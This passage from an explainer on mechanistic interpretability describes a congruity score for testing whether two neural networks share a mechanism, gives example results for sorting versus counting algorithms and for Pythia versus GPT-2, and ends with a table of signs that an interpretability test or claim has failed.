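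Sometimes it is enough to know that two networks share a mechanism, without knowing what it is. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) change parts of each network that don't affect its behaviour, which produces variants with the same mechanism. They then compare internal activations. If a network's activations are at least as similar to the other network's as to those of its own variants, the two networks probably share a mechanism. The resulting score, congruity, runs from 0 to 1.

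One test used networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. It compared six hand-written algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, with 100 variants of each. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. For the task of naming the recipient, average congruity was at least 0.73 within each of two model families, Pythia and GPT-2, and 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

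A high score would be a good reason to try a small model's abstraction on a larger model. The larger model still needs its own test, because the comparison relies on linear similarity and on knowing which parts are irrelevant.

### Signs that a test or a claim has failed

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Texts with the same high-level value give clearly different results. | Tau merges values that have different effects. |
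| Accuracy is high, but the output probabilities differ. | The score uses only the most likely output. |
| The abstraction passes with few swaps and fails with many. | The average mostly reflected mild interventions. |
| The same search succeeds on a randomly initialised network. | The maps are flexible enough to do the task themselves. |
| The score drops on new names or topics. | The map memorised details of its training inputs. |
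| A rival algorithm scores equally well. | The interventions can't separate the algorithms, or the maps are too flexible. |
| Repeated runs of a sampled model are identical. | The system reuses a seed or stored answers, so the runs count as one. |
| Every component passes, but the whole system fails. | The components share a seed, or their tests used different inputs from those they receive in the system. |
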